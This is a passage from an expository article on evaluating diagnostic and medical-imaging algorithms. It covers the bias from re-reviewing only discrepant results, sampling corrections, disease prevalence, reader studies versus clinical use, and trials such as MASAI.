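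Nobody knows how often this happened in the lung reviews, because the researchers included no marks that they knew to be wrong. They could have added decoys from the thousands of abnormalities that the original radiologists marked as not being nodules, choosing spots where all four agreed. They could also have added established nodules of about the same size, to see how often the reviewers rejected a real one.

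The acceptance rates for the decoys and the established nodules would then give a correction:

share of marks that are real = (marks accepted − decoys accepted) / (established nodules accepted − decoys accepted)

In LUNA16, at least three experts accepted 69 of the 127 marks, or 54%. Suppose they had also accepted 90% of the established nodules and 10% of the decoys. The estimated share of real nodules among the marks would then be (0.54 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 55%, which is about 70 marks and close to the raw count. If they had accepted 40% of the decoys, the estimate would fall to 29%, or about 36 marks. The calculation assumes that experts accept decoys as often as they accept the software's own mistakes, so researchers should choose decoys that look like those mistakes.

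### How many experts have to agree

The number of nodules added in LUNA16 ranged from 41 to 108, depending on how many experts had to accept a mark. Researchers should therefore set the required number of votes before the review, and the natural choice is the number used for the original key. If a nodule needed three votes to enter the original key but only one to be added in the review, the algorithm would gain credit for lesions that the original rule would have left out.

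The two procedures aren't equivalent, even with the same number of votes. The original radiologists searched every scan, and then each saw the other three's marks before deciding. The experts in LUNA16's review judged independently, which makes agreement harder to reach, but they didn't have to search the scans.

Finding a nodule is harder than recognising one. A chest CT scan can have hundreds of slices, and a nodule 4 mm wide appears on only a few of them. A reviewer shown a marked spot only has to decide what it is. If each of the four original radiologists had an even chance of finding a particular nodule independently, all four would miss it only one time in 16. The nodules that all four missed were therefore mostly ones that a radiologist searching alone would be likely to miss. The experts who later recognised these nodules would probably have missed them too if they had searched the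 scans alone.

Researchers who want to know how often doctors would find these nodules unaided need to give the unmarked scans to radiologists who haven't seen them. They should mix these scans with others and let the radiologists work at their usual pace.

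## Correcting the scores after the review

When experts confirm that some of an algorithm's false positives are real lesions, adding those lesions to the answer key and scoring the algorithm again mostly corrects its false-alarm count, because the experts have examined the marks in question. It doesn't correct sensitivity, the share of all lesions that the algorithm finds, because the experts looked for new lesions only where the algorithm had already marked them. Each lesion they accept is added to the key as a hit for the algorithm, while any lesion that both the algorithm and the original readers missed is left out.

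Laboratory scientists encountered the same problem when they evaluated tests for infections. They call the procedure discrepant analysis. It involves re-checking only the cases where a new test and the reference standard disagree, changing the reference standard wherever the re-check contradicts it, and rescoring the test.

### What a coin flip gains from a review

Suppose 200 of the 2,000 cases in a test set are diseased. The reference standard finds 180 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the 1,800 healthy cases. The test being evaluated is a coin flip, so it calls half of every group positive.

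| Reference standard | Coin | Truly diseased | Truly healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Positive | Negative | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Negative | Positive | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Negative | Negative | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Against this reference standard the coin has 50% sensitivity (135 of 270) and 50% specificity (865 of 1,730), which is what a coin deserves.

A reviewer who never makes a mistake then re-checks the 1,000 disagreements. Of the 865 cases that were positive only by the coin, the reviewer finds that ten are diseased and relabels them as positive in the key. Of the 135 that were positive only by the reference standard, the reviewer finds that 45 are healthy and relabels them as negative. The coin's sensitivity is now 145/235, or 61.7%, and its specificity is 910/1,765, or 51.6%.

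Every change the reviewer made was right. But the reference standard had wrongly labeled 90 healthy cases as diseased, and the coin happened to agree with it on 45 of them. Nobody re-checked those 45, so they still count as disease that the coin detected. The other 45 no longer count as misses.

| What the reviewer re-checks | Coin's sensitivity | Coin's specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 135/270 (50.0%) | 865/1,730 (50.0%) |
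| All disagreements | 145/235 (61.7%) | 910/1,765 (51.6%) |
| False positives only | 145/280 (51.8%) | 865/1,720 (50.3%) |
| False positives only, lenient reviewer | 316/451 (70.1%) | 865/1,549 (55.8%) |
| All 2,000 cases | 100/200 (50.0%) | 900/1,800 (50.0%) |

Reviewing only the false positives, as LUNA16's organisers did, raises the coin's sensitivity by less than two points if the reviewer is perfect. The greater risk is a lenient reviewer, such as the one in the fourth row, who accepts all ten diseased cases but also one in five of the 855 healthy ones. The key then lists 171 healthy cases as diseased, and the coin gets credit for finding all of them.

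A rate of one in five is plausible. In the breast-screening experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers corrected 63% of the software's errors on benign coarse calcifications but only 21% (9 of 42) of its errors on benign masses. Even if some of those masses justified a recall, a reviewer who leaves a benign mass in an answer key turns a false alarm into a detection.

The re-check raises the coin's measured sensitivity more when the disease is rarer. If only 40 of the 2,000 cases were diseased and the reference standard made errors at the same rates, a perfect re-check of all the disagreements would raise it from 50% to 79%. Most of the reference standard's positives would then be false, and the re-check would remove only the half of those false positives that the coin had called negative. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* also reports that, for laboratory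 tests in general, the bias is usually upward and the proportion of abnormal specimens matters most for sensitivity and positive predictive value when that proportion is low.

Good algorithms can also gain from the correction. Suppose an algorithm misses the same 20 diseased cases as the reference standard and gets everything else right. It disagrees with the reference standard only on the 90 healthy cases that the standard labels as diseased. The reviewer sides with the algorithm on all 90, so its corrected score is perfect even though its true sensitivity is 90%.

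### The dispute over chlamydia tests

In the 1990s, laboratories were moving from cell culture to tests that amplify the DNA of *Chlamydia trachomatis*, a sexually transmitted bacterium. Culture misses many infections but very rarely gives a positive result when there is no infection. When the new tests detected infections that culture had missed, those results counted as false positives, so researchers retested the specimens and reclassified patients as infected if they could confirm the infection.

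Alula Hadgu, a statistician at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, criticised discrepant analysis in *The Lancet* in 1996, and William Miller analysed its bias in more detail in 1998. Defenders replied that relying on culture was worse. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* compared the two methods under conditions typical of chlamydia testing and concluded that discrepant analysis gave a small bias in specificity, generally smaller than the bias from relying on culture. Its conclusion about sensitivity was more cautious, because the accuracy of those estimates depended critically on whether culture's specificity was exactly 100% or slightly less.

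A hypothetical example shows why both parts of that conclusion are plausible. In a group of 2,000 people, 200 are infected, and culture detects 140 of them with no false positives. The new test has a true sensitivity of 90% and a true specificity of 99%, and its errors are independent of culture's.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True performance | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Scored against culture | 90.0% | 96.1% |
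| After retesting the new test's extra positives | 92.8% | 99.0% |

Retesting makes the estimated specificity almost exactly right, but it makes the estimated sensitivity nearly three points too high. If culture wrongly flags just 1% of the uninfected people, though, the new test's estimated sensitivity after retesting falls to about 85%, which is too low.

Hadgu (2001) did not accept the defence, and used a typical published example in *Discrepant analysis* to argue that the method can overstate both sensitivity and specificity by enough to matter clinically. The article's deeper objection, which applies whatever the size of the bias, is that a new test should play no part in deciding who has the disease. In discrepant analysis it does, because its results determine which specimens are tested again.

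Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) took a middle position in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*. They pointed out that the rescored figures are always higher than the originals, but that either set may be closer to the truth. In the coin example above, the original scores were exactly right. For the chlamydia test with a slightly unreliable culture, the original sensitivity would have been about 80%, so the rescored 85% was nearer to the true 90%.

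I think the defenders were right about chlamydia specificity, but that their argument doesn't apply to medical images. It depends on a reference standard that almost never gives a false positive, and radiologists reading CT scans give many. It is also safest when the test and the reference standard make unrelated mistakes, but a faint nodule is hard for both the algorithm and the radiologists. And the chlamydia laboratories could run a different kind of test on the specimen, while the reviewer of a scan is usually another doctor looking at the same image.

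Later methodologists have mostly agreed with the critics. The systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reports that discrepant analysis is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* (2024) gives it as an example of how bias gets into diagnostic studies. Laboratories still use it. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* (2026), the test's positive agreement rose to 95.3% after researchers investigated 62 discrepant results.

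### The FDA's position

FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) tells manufacturers not to estimate performance from results altered by discrepant analysis. The guidance isn't binding and covers tests with yes-or-no results, but its reasoning also applies to algorithms that mark images.

Its worked example has 220 people, each tested with a new test and an imperfect older one. The two tests agree on 211 people, or 95.9%. A definitive test on the nine disagreements shows that the new test was right in eight. If researchers correct the table with these results, the apparent agreement rises to 219 out of 220, or 99.5%, and the new test seems to find 45 of 46 diseased people, or 97.8%. But the example also gives everyone's true disease status, which shows that both tests were wrong about seven of the people they agreed on. The new test's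 real sensitivity was 44 out of 51, or 86.3%, which is closer to the uncorrected figure of 90.9% than to the corrected one.

Agreement can't fall under this procedure, because a re-check can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The FDA notes that agreement would improve even if a coin flip replaced the definitive test. If one coin replaced the test being evaluated and a second coin replaced the reviewer, agreement in the 2,000 cases above would rise from 50% to about 75%.

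The FDA acknowledges that a definitive re-check can show which of two methods is right more often. In its example, the new test got seven more people right than the old one, since the two did equally well where they agreed. The re-check can't show how much better the new test would do on other patients.

*Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared an algorithm for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, with the hospital's own radiology reports. The researchers accepted the answer when the two agreed and had reviewers decide the other cases. If the reviewers judged well, the number of disagreements in which each was right is a fair comparison. The study probably overestimates the sensitivity of both, because nobody looked for clots that both had missed. The reviewers could also see the report and the algorithm's output while deciding, which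 may have biased them towards one or the other.

According to the FDA, a re-check can give unbiased estimates of sensitivity and specificity only if it is itself a reference standard and includes at least some of the cases on which the test and the comparison method agreed. Where no reference standard exists and none can be constructed, the FDA wants the results reported as "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" so that readers don't mistake them for measures of accuracy.

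### Sampling the agreements

Reviewers don't need to re-check every agreement. They can take a random sample and weight it. Researchers first sort the cases into four piles: both positive (1), only the algorithm positive (2), only the reference standard positive (3) and both negative (4). If n is the number of cases in a pile and r is the share of the reviewed ones that turn out to be diseased, then

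sensitivity = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂) / (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + n₃r₃ + n₄r₄)

Specificity follows in the same way from the healthy shares, 1 − r.

In the coin-flip example, the reviewer would check all 1,000 disagreements and a random fifth of the 1,000 agreements, which is 27 cases from pile 1 and 173 from pile 4. On average, 18 of the 27 and 2 of the 173 would be diseased. Each sampled case represents five, so we estimate 90 diseased cases in pile 1 and ten in pile 4. With the ten in pile 2 and 90 in pile 3, sensitivity comes to 100/200, which is the coin's true 50%. The correction requires 200 extra reviews, and its result varies a little with the sample. A sample with no diseased cases from pile 4 would give 52.6% and one with five would give 46.5%, but both are much closer to the true value than the uncorrected 61.7%.

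Hawkins and colleagues worked out the margin of error for this design. In their hypothetical study of 3,000 specimens, a definitive test on 200 from each pile changes the estimated sensitivity from 90% to 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points. A simple random sample would need definitive tests on about 1,450 specimens, instead of 800, to reach the same precision. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues caution that researchers still need to establish whether such modified designs remove enough of the bias. The calculation is sound if the reviewer is always right, but sampling doesn't correct for a reviewer's mistakes.

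It also requires many reviews when disease is rare. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* tested software that looks for lung clots on CT scans of 5,042 patients scanned for other reasons. Radiologists reviewed all 93 scans that the software had flagged and a random 107 of the other 4,949. Each of the 107 stood for about 46 scans, so one missed clot among them would have implied about 46 among the 4,949. Even if the sample had contained no missed clots, there could still have been about 140 among the 4,949, more than the 93 scans the software flagged. For the scores on all 5,042 scans, the researchers assumed that every unreviewed negative was correct. They had limited the reviews to 200 because the hospital was short of radiologists and the study had no funding.

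A protection that takes less work is to have more independent readings of each case. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026), two radiologists and three programs read 3,902 examinations for bleeding in the skull. All five called 3,517 of them negative, and nobody re-checked those. Adjudication of the other 385 confirmed 176 bleeds, eight of which both radiologists had missed. A bleed could be missing from the answer key only if all five readings missed it. Checking a random sample of 300 unanimous negatives and finding no bleeds would have added little, because about 35 bleeds could still have been missed among the 3,517. This approach is weakest for bleeds so faint that all five readers tend to miss them.

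When the task is to find lesions on a scan, there is no list of pile 4 to sample at random, because everyone overlooked those lesions. Someone has to search whole scans again to find them. If a careful search takes ten minutes, four radiologists would need about 67 hours for 100 scans, but only about 15 hours to judge all of LUNA16's false positives. This difference in time is probably the main reason researchers review only the false positives.

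### Treating both sides alike

The bias distorts a comparison most when only one side's false positives are reviewed. Suppose an answer key lists 100 nodules and omits 20 real ones. An algorithm and a radiologist perform equally well, each finding 90 of the listed nodules and ten of the omitted ones, including five omitted nodules that both find.

| Whose false positives the experts review | Nodules in the key | Algorithm's sensitivity | Radiologist's sensitivity |
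|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 100 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| The algorithm's | 110 | 90.9% | 86.4% |
| Both | 115 | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| (All 20 omitted nodules found) | 120 | 83.3% | 83.3% |

When reviewers check only the algorithm's marks, it scores four and a half points higher than an equally good expert. When they check the expert's marks too, the two scores are equal again, but both are still too high.

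This kind of review can also favour people. *The role of computer-assisted radiographer reporting in lung cancer screening programmes* (2022) tested radiographers, who take the scans, against the radiologists' reports. When a radiographer reported a nodule that the radiologist had not recorded, a second radiologist rechecked the scan, but nodules that neither had noticed got no such check.

Researchers should re-check misses as well as false positives. A lesion in the answer key may be a harmless shadow that the original experts mistook for a nodule, and whoever ignored it was right. If researchers re-check only the algorithm's misses, each such entry they delete raises the algorithm's sensitivity. Each deletion also raises the sensitivity of readers who ignored the shadow, but gives a false positive to readers who marked it. The re-check should therefore cover every entry that the algorithm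 or any reader missed.

The amount of re-checking depends on how many false alarms the panel raised. CAMELYON16's 11 pathologists raised only about 13 in total on the healthy slides, which an expert could re-check in a morning. A large panel that recalls many healthy patients could raise at least one false alarm on most of the cases, and then re-checking every case is simpler.

A list that mixes marks from the algorithm and the human readers with a sample of their agreements also keeps the reviewers blind to the source, with almost no extra work. In *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, two senior radiologists judged possible findings on chest X-rays without knowing the patient's age or sex or who had written the original report. But every finding on their list was one that the algorithm had flagged and the report had not, so the blinding could not hide where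 the findings came from. The clot study hid the source better because its reviewers judged the 93 flagged scans and the 107 unflagged ones together, without seeing the software's answers.

Besides the number of votes needed to change the key, researchers should decide beforehand which marks go to review and what happens to cases the reviewers can't settle. This takes little effort and prevents researchers from choosing a favorable rule later. In the meningitis study, 34 of the 62 discrepant results remained unresolved, five of them because too little of the specimen was left to test. For ambiguous test results, FDA suggests calculating performance twice, once counting them all as positive and once counting them all as negative. Researchers could do the same with marks on which the reviewers split, and the gap between the two scores would show how much depends on those marks.

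### When to leave the scores alone

If a review covers only the algorithm's false positives, researchers should report its results beside the original scores, not in place of them. They can state how many of the false positives experts judged to be real lesions and how many experts agreed. Readers can then see that the original false-alarm rate is too high without having to accept a new sensitivity that nobody has measured.

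*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) follows this practice for an FDA-cleared laboratory test. The researchers investigated the discrepant results with additional tests and published the findings, but they calculated performance from the original, unresolved results. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* (2026) is an example from imaging. The software flagged some rib fractures on chest X-rays that the radiology reports did not mention, and the researchers checked 11 of these cases against a CT scan from the same hospital visit. They chose these 11 because a CT scan existed and the case was clinically relevant, so the share of real fractures among them is weak evidence about the rest. The researchers treated the check as exploratory.

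A full rescoring is justified when the re-check is more reliable than the original key, covers errors by both the algorithm and the doctors, and includes a sample of the agreements. Researchers should still report both sets of scores, because readers ought to know if the algorithm beats the doctors only after the correction.

Correcting the dataset itself is a separate decision, and the case for it is much stronger. If a confirmed nodule is missing from a public answer key, every future algorithm that finds it will be given a false positive, and developers who use the key for training will train their software to ignore similar nodules. LUNA16's organisers released the additional nodules their reviewers found so that others could use them to develop detection systems.

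A corrected key is slightly biased towards the algorithm that helped to write it. It includes the overlooked nodules that algorithm could find, but not those that only a different kind of algorithm or a patient radiologist would have noticed. Later systems similar to that algorithm will therefore score slightly too high against the key, and systems that work differently will score slightly too low. The dataset's maintainers can limit this bias by adding marks from several dissimilar algorithms and some new human readings before the experts review them. They should also number each version and keep the old labels, because scores on the corrected key aren't comparable with scores on the original.

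## What a reader study says about performance in the clinic

Even a score that needs no correction describes only the cases, doctors and conditions in the reader study. A hospital has different patients, fewer of whom have the disease, and its doctors know that someone will act on their decisions. Researchers can adjust for some of these differences mathematically, but they can measure the effects of others only when doctors use the software on patients.

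### A different mix of cases

The hurried pathologists in CAMELYON16 found 62.8% of the lymph node slides that contained tumour. That figure is a weighted average. They found 92.9% of the 22 slides with a macrometastasis and 38.3% of the 27 with only smaller deposits, so

sensitivity = (22/49) × 92.9% + (27/49) × 38.3% = 62.8%

The weights come from the organisers' choice of slides, and a hospital can replace them with its own. If 80% of its positive slides have a macrometastasis, the same pathologists working at the same speed would find about 82% of the positive slides (0.8 × 92.9% + 0.2 × 38.3%). The table gives the same calculation for the pathologist who had no time limit, assuming the three slides this person missed all had only small deposits.

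| Positive slides with a macrometastasis | Panel with a time limit | Pathologist without one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 91% | 42 points |
| 45% (the test set) | 63% | 94% | 31 points |
| 80% | 82% | 98% | 16 points |

The gap is smaller in the last row than in the first because the slides are easier, not because anyone reads better. An algorithm's lead over the panel would shrink for the same reason, since that lead came almost entirely from small deposits. Any hospital can do this calculation if the researchers report sensitivity separately for each kind of case.

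Reweighting can't supply cases that the study left out. LUNA25 had no nodules smaller than 5 mm or larger than 15 mm, so we can't tell from its results how the winner would do on a 3 mm nodule. PI-CAI excluded men who already had a diagnosis of significant prostate cancer, a rule that can leave out men under active surveillance, whose doctors monitor a known cancer instead of treating it. In *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance* (Hall, 2026), prostate software tested on 600 men had an AUC of 0.813 overall and a significantly lower one in the men under surveillance. Those men all have some tumour already, which presumably makes the dangerous tumours harder to pick out, much as size-matching does with lung nodules.

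### When the disease is rare

The positive predictive value is the share of positive calls that are correct. It changes with how common the disease is, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 10,000 people take it.

| | Half have the disease | 0.6% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 5,000 | 60 |
| Cases found | 4,500 | 54 |
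| False alarms | 500 | 994 |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 5% |
| Negative calls that are correct | 90% | 99.9% |

Calculating with odds is a quicker way to get the same answer. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 0.9/0.1 = 9 for this test. Odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, and odds of 6 to 994 become 54 to 994.

In breast screening, about 0.6% of women have a cancer that doctors can detect at the time of screening. A test that recalled 10% of the healthy women would overload the clinics. Radiologists recall far fewer. In the Swedish trial MASAI, they recalled about 2% of all the women they screened.

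The same calculation applies to PI-CAI, where a third of the men in the reader study had significant cancer, compared with about 4% in the London screening trial IP1-PROSTAGRAM. At the panel's sensitivity of 89.4% and specificity of 57.7%, about 51% of positive calls would be correct in the reader study and about 8% in the screening trial. The algorithm had half as many false positives at the same sensitivity, which would raise those shares to 68% and 15%. Per thousand men, it would produce about 140 fewer false positives than the panel in the reader study and about 200 fewer in the screening trial, so its advantage would matter more in screening, if it held up there.

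An algorithm's lead over radiologists in a reader study might not hold in screening, because screening services can also change the threshold. In their 2025 protocol, Saha and colleagues use a PI-RADS score of 3 or more as the cutoff for men with suspected cancer and 4 or more for screening, in line with recommendations. An algorithm's lead over radiologists who count every 3 as positive may be much smaller when radiologists count only scores of 4 or more.

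### Doctors in a study and doctors at work

Readers also move their thresholds without being told to. Mastrianni and colleagues note that a person's threshold varies with how common the disease is and with the harms and benefits the person has in mind. An enriched reader study changes both, because it contains far more cancer than the reader is used to and no patient has an unnecessary biopsy if the reader is too cautious.

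Three groups of radiologists have read scans from PI-CAI's test set of 1,000 men. The third group is the 61 readers in *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* when they worked without the algorithm.

| Readers | Men | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists, in routine practice | 1,000 | 96.1% | 69.0% |
| PI-CAI panel | 400 | 89.4% | 57.7% |
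| The 61 readers, unaided | 360 | 94.3% | 46.7% |

Both study groups called many more healthy men positive than the original radiologists did. This could be because readers in a test fear missing a cancer but face no consequences for a false alarm. But the groups differed in other ways too, so it's impossible to tell from the table how much of the difference came from the setting and how much from the readers.

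*The "Laboratory" Effect* (David Gur and colleagues, 2008) compared how nine radiologists read screening mammograms in the clinic and in the laboratory. In the laboratory, they reread mammograms that they had themselves read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. On average they did significantly better in the clinic, and they differed less from one another there. The study may somewhat overstate performance in the clinic, since a cancer often gets into such a set because the doctor who read the mammogram at the time found it.

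In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

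The two results can be reconciled because Evans and colleagues' main finding concerns missed cancers, while Gur and colleagues considered sensitivity and specificity together. A doctor who becomes more reluctant to call a mammogram suspicious misses more cancers but also recalls fewer healthy women, and may be no less accurate overall. Doctors have good reason to become more reluctant in ordinary screening. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists in the German programme read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

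An algorithm's threshold stays the same however rare cancer is, but doctors may miss more cases when cancer is rare. If they do, a reader study with an enriched set understates how many extra cancers software could find in practice. If doctors are more accurate at work because they have the patient's history and can consult colleagues, the study overstates the software's advantage. Both could be true in the same hospital. The first problem affects AUC less than sensitivity, because a reader who only shifts the threshold stays on the same ROC curve.

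### One prostate algorithm in three populations

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing the algorithm on patients from another setting. Saha and colleagues did this with PI-CAI-2B, the successor to PI-CAI's algorithm, in SCARLET-1, published in *Radiology* in October 2026. They had trained it on more than 18,000 scans from 14 countries, none from the three trials that supplied the test scans. Hall reports the agreement figures, the AUCs and a comparison with the radiologists.

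| Trial | Men | AUC | Against the radiologists, at a strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME, suspected cancer, 11 countries | 476 | 0.86 | |
| STHLM3-MRI, screening, Stockholm | 1,108 | 0.89 | About 26% more high-grade cancers, more than twice the unnecessary biopsies |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM, screening, London | 390 | 0.84 | Similar number of significant cancers, over 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies |

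The AUCs are a little below the 0.91 that PI-CAI's algorithm had on scans from Dutch and Norwegian hospitals, but they are good for scans from elsewhere. Saha and colleagues conclude that the algorithm performed about as well as standard-of-care readings.

The last column shows that a screening service can learn little from an AUC about results in its own patients. The researchers chose a threshold with 73% to 76% sensitivity and 88% to 90% specificity and compared the algorithm with the radiologists in men who had tissue results. In Stockholm the algorithm found more cancers than the radiologists but required many more biopsies. In London it required fewer biopsies, although its AUC was lower there.

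The radiologists probably explain much of the difference. If Stockholm's radiologists sent few men for biopsy and London's sent many, an algorithm with one fixed threshold would flag more men than the radiologists did in Stockholm and fewer in London. The algorithm could produce the Stockholm result without being better than the radiologists. On a bell-shaped ROC curve with an area of 0.89, a reader who goes from a 5% to a 10% false-positive rate raises sensitivity from about 54% to about 67%, finding 26% more cancers with twice as many false alarms and no gain in skill. Some of the radiologists could have had roughly the same result by lowering their own threshold.

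SCARLET-1's results also varied by hospital. *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening* (Yesil, 2026) reports that, across 25 sites, the AUC was at least 0.90 at 32% and below 0.80 at 28%. In a Dutch news report, *AI spoort prostaatkanker op met wisselend resultaat* (van den Elsen, 2026), the study's leader, Henkjan Huisman, says that good results in one hospital don't automatically mean the software is equally reliable in another.

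Huisman's warning is sensible, but the site figures are weak evidence for it. PRIME's 476 men came from 18 cities, or about 26 men per city, eight of them with cancer. If the software's true AUC were 0.86 everywhere, the AUC measured in a sample of that size would have a standard error of about 0.09. Chance alone would then put about a quarter of the sites below 0.80 and a third at 0.90 or above, which is almost what the researchers found. If most of the 25 sites were that small, the spread is very little evidence of real differences between the hospitals.

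Image quality is a better explanation for any real differences. In Yesil, the AUC was 0.88 on good scans and 0.78 on poor ones, and each of these groups should be much larger than a single site. Age, ethnicity and the other patient characteristics changed the AUC by only 0.02 on average. A hospital can act on the image quality result more easily than on a site average, because it can check its scans before it buys the software. PI-CAI could not have shown the effect clearly, because it included only men whose scans were good enough for diagnosis.

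### Doctors with the algorithm on the screen

All of this evidence comes from testing the algorithm alone. Unlike a standalone comparison, an assisted-reading study measures how much doctors change their minds when they see the algorithm's answer, and whether they do so in the right cases.

In a crossover design, the 61 readers assessed each of their scans twice, four weeks apart, once with the output of PI-CAI's algorithm and once without it. With the algorithm, they changed their score for 33% of the readings, with slightly more downgrades than upgrades.

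In PI-CAI, the algorithm working alone had half the panel's false positives. When the 61 readers in the reader study used it, their false-positive rate fell much less, from 53.3% to 49.9%, which removed about one false alarm in 16. Their sensitivity also rose from 94.3% to 96.8%, so part of the benefit was finding more cancers, though only about three more among 122. The two studies used different readers and scans, which accounts for some of the difference. Even so, the software probably would not halve a hospital's unnecessary biopsies if doctors kept the final say.

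In both designs, non-experts had more to gain than experts. In the panel study, non-experts had lower AUCs than experts and so were further behind the algorithm. In the assisted study, the help raised AUC by 0.053 for non-experts and by 0.018 for experts.

The score scale in the assisted study would be hard to carry over to a screening clinic. The researchers rescaled the algorithm's scores to run from 1 to 10, using 420 scans from three of the four hospitals in the test, so that a tenth of the men would get each score. A third of the men had cancer, and a 10 was a strong warning. If a screening service rescaled the scores the same way on its own patients, a tenth of them would still get a 10. With cancer in only 4% of men, at least six in ten of those warnings would be false, and doctors might soon learn to ignore them.

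Accuracy scores also don't measure speed. PI-CAI's original algorithm combined five systems and took an average of 30.5 minutes per scan on ordinary cloud hardware, according to Saha and colleagues' protocol. They estimated that PI-CAI-2B would take 4 to 7 minutes.

### Years of use in one hospital system

Readers in a study use an algorithm for a few sessions, usually after a short training exercise. By contrast, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists for years. Between 2019 and 2022, a large American health system introduced software at eight sites that looks for pulmonary embolism on chest CT scans. The researchers linked 117,063 scans to the software's output, the radiologists' reports and the patients' later records.

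The radiologists agreed with the software 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. They rejected 30% of its positive findings in the first year of use, but only 12% by the second. A crossover study with two sessions would have measured only the early period, when they were more sceptical.

It isn't clear whether this is good news. The radiologists may have learned from experience that the flags were usually right, or they may have started checking less carefully, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say their data fit both explanations. A meta-analysis they cite found that such software has 88% sensitivity and 86% specificity. With that accuracy, 84% of its flags would be right only if nearly half of the scanned patients had a clot, which would be surprisingly many for a scan that doctors order on suspicion. So either this hospital's software was considerably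 more specific than the average in the meta-analysis, or the radiologists accepted some false alarms.

The hospital data also cover workload and patient outcomes. The number of scans rose by 16%, and the average radiologist's monthly total nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4. The average time from ordering a scan to a diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours, and death rates at 30 days, 90 days and a year hardly changed. For patients with a clot, the time to diagnosis rose from 3.2 to 3.6 hours, even though the software moves flagged scans to the front of the queue. The researchers suggest that radiologists spent longer reviewing flagged findings. A hospital that bought the software mainly to diagnose clots faster would not have seen that benefit, and nobody could have predicted this from the software's accuracy.

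This study has no answer key, so it can't show how accurate the radiologists or the software were. It also has no randomised comparison, and staffing, patients and the software's interface all changed over the same years. The death rate could stay steady even if the software had a small benefit or harm. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the software's staggered introduction to estimate its effect.

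Doctors' habits also differed widely after five years. Some radiologists rejected half of the software's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. The average from a reader study describes a typical doctor using the software, and a hospital may have few doctors like that.

### A randomised trial of breast screening

MASAI, the trial in Sweden's national breast screening programme, is the strongest evidence of this kind. Researchers randomly assigned women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI arm, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the software's findings.

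*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the interim analysis of 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it found 5.1, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both arms. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives final detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without it, a 29% increase, and reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

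The most recent results cover interval cancers, a measure of what screening missed. The AI arm had 12% fewer of them. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to test whether AI support was no worse, and it met that criterion. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI support, at just over 80% compared with about 74%, and specificity was 98.5% in both arms.

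MASAI tested a way of organising the work, so a comparison of software with radiologists could not have produced these results. Software that performs no better than a radiologist can still improve a screening programme if it directs second readings to the mammograms that need them. Accurate software can fail to improve a programme if nobody changes who reads what. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* lists several mammography systems with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.93 on Norwegian data and suggests that standalone accuracy may have reached a plateau. In that case, the remaining gains would have to come from how radiologists and software share the reading.

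The standalone studies and the trial both indicate that the software reads mammograms about as well as a radiologist. Otherwise, replacing the second reader with the software for nine of its ten possible scores would have caused more cancers to be missed. The European panel cites two non-randomised studies that also support this. One detected 17% more cancers with 34% less reading, and the other detected 18% more. These gains are smaller than MASAI's 29%, but the programmes used AI in different ways, and the women and radiologists in the compared groups may have differed.

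It is unclear from the trial how much the extra cancers matter. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but interval cancers fell only from about 1.8 to about 1.6 per 1,000. So most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms before the next visit. Finding them early may still save lives, and the panel takes it as a sign of benefit that most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. But some might never have harmed the woman. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish these from cancers that were found sooner, because if the AI arm only found cancers sooner, it should find fewer next time.

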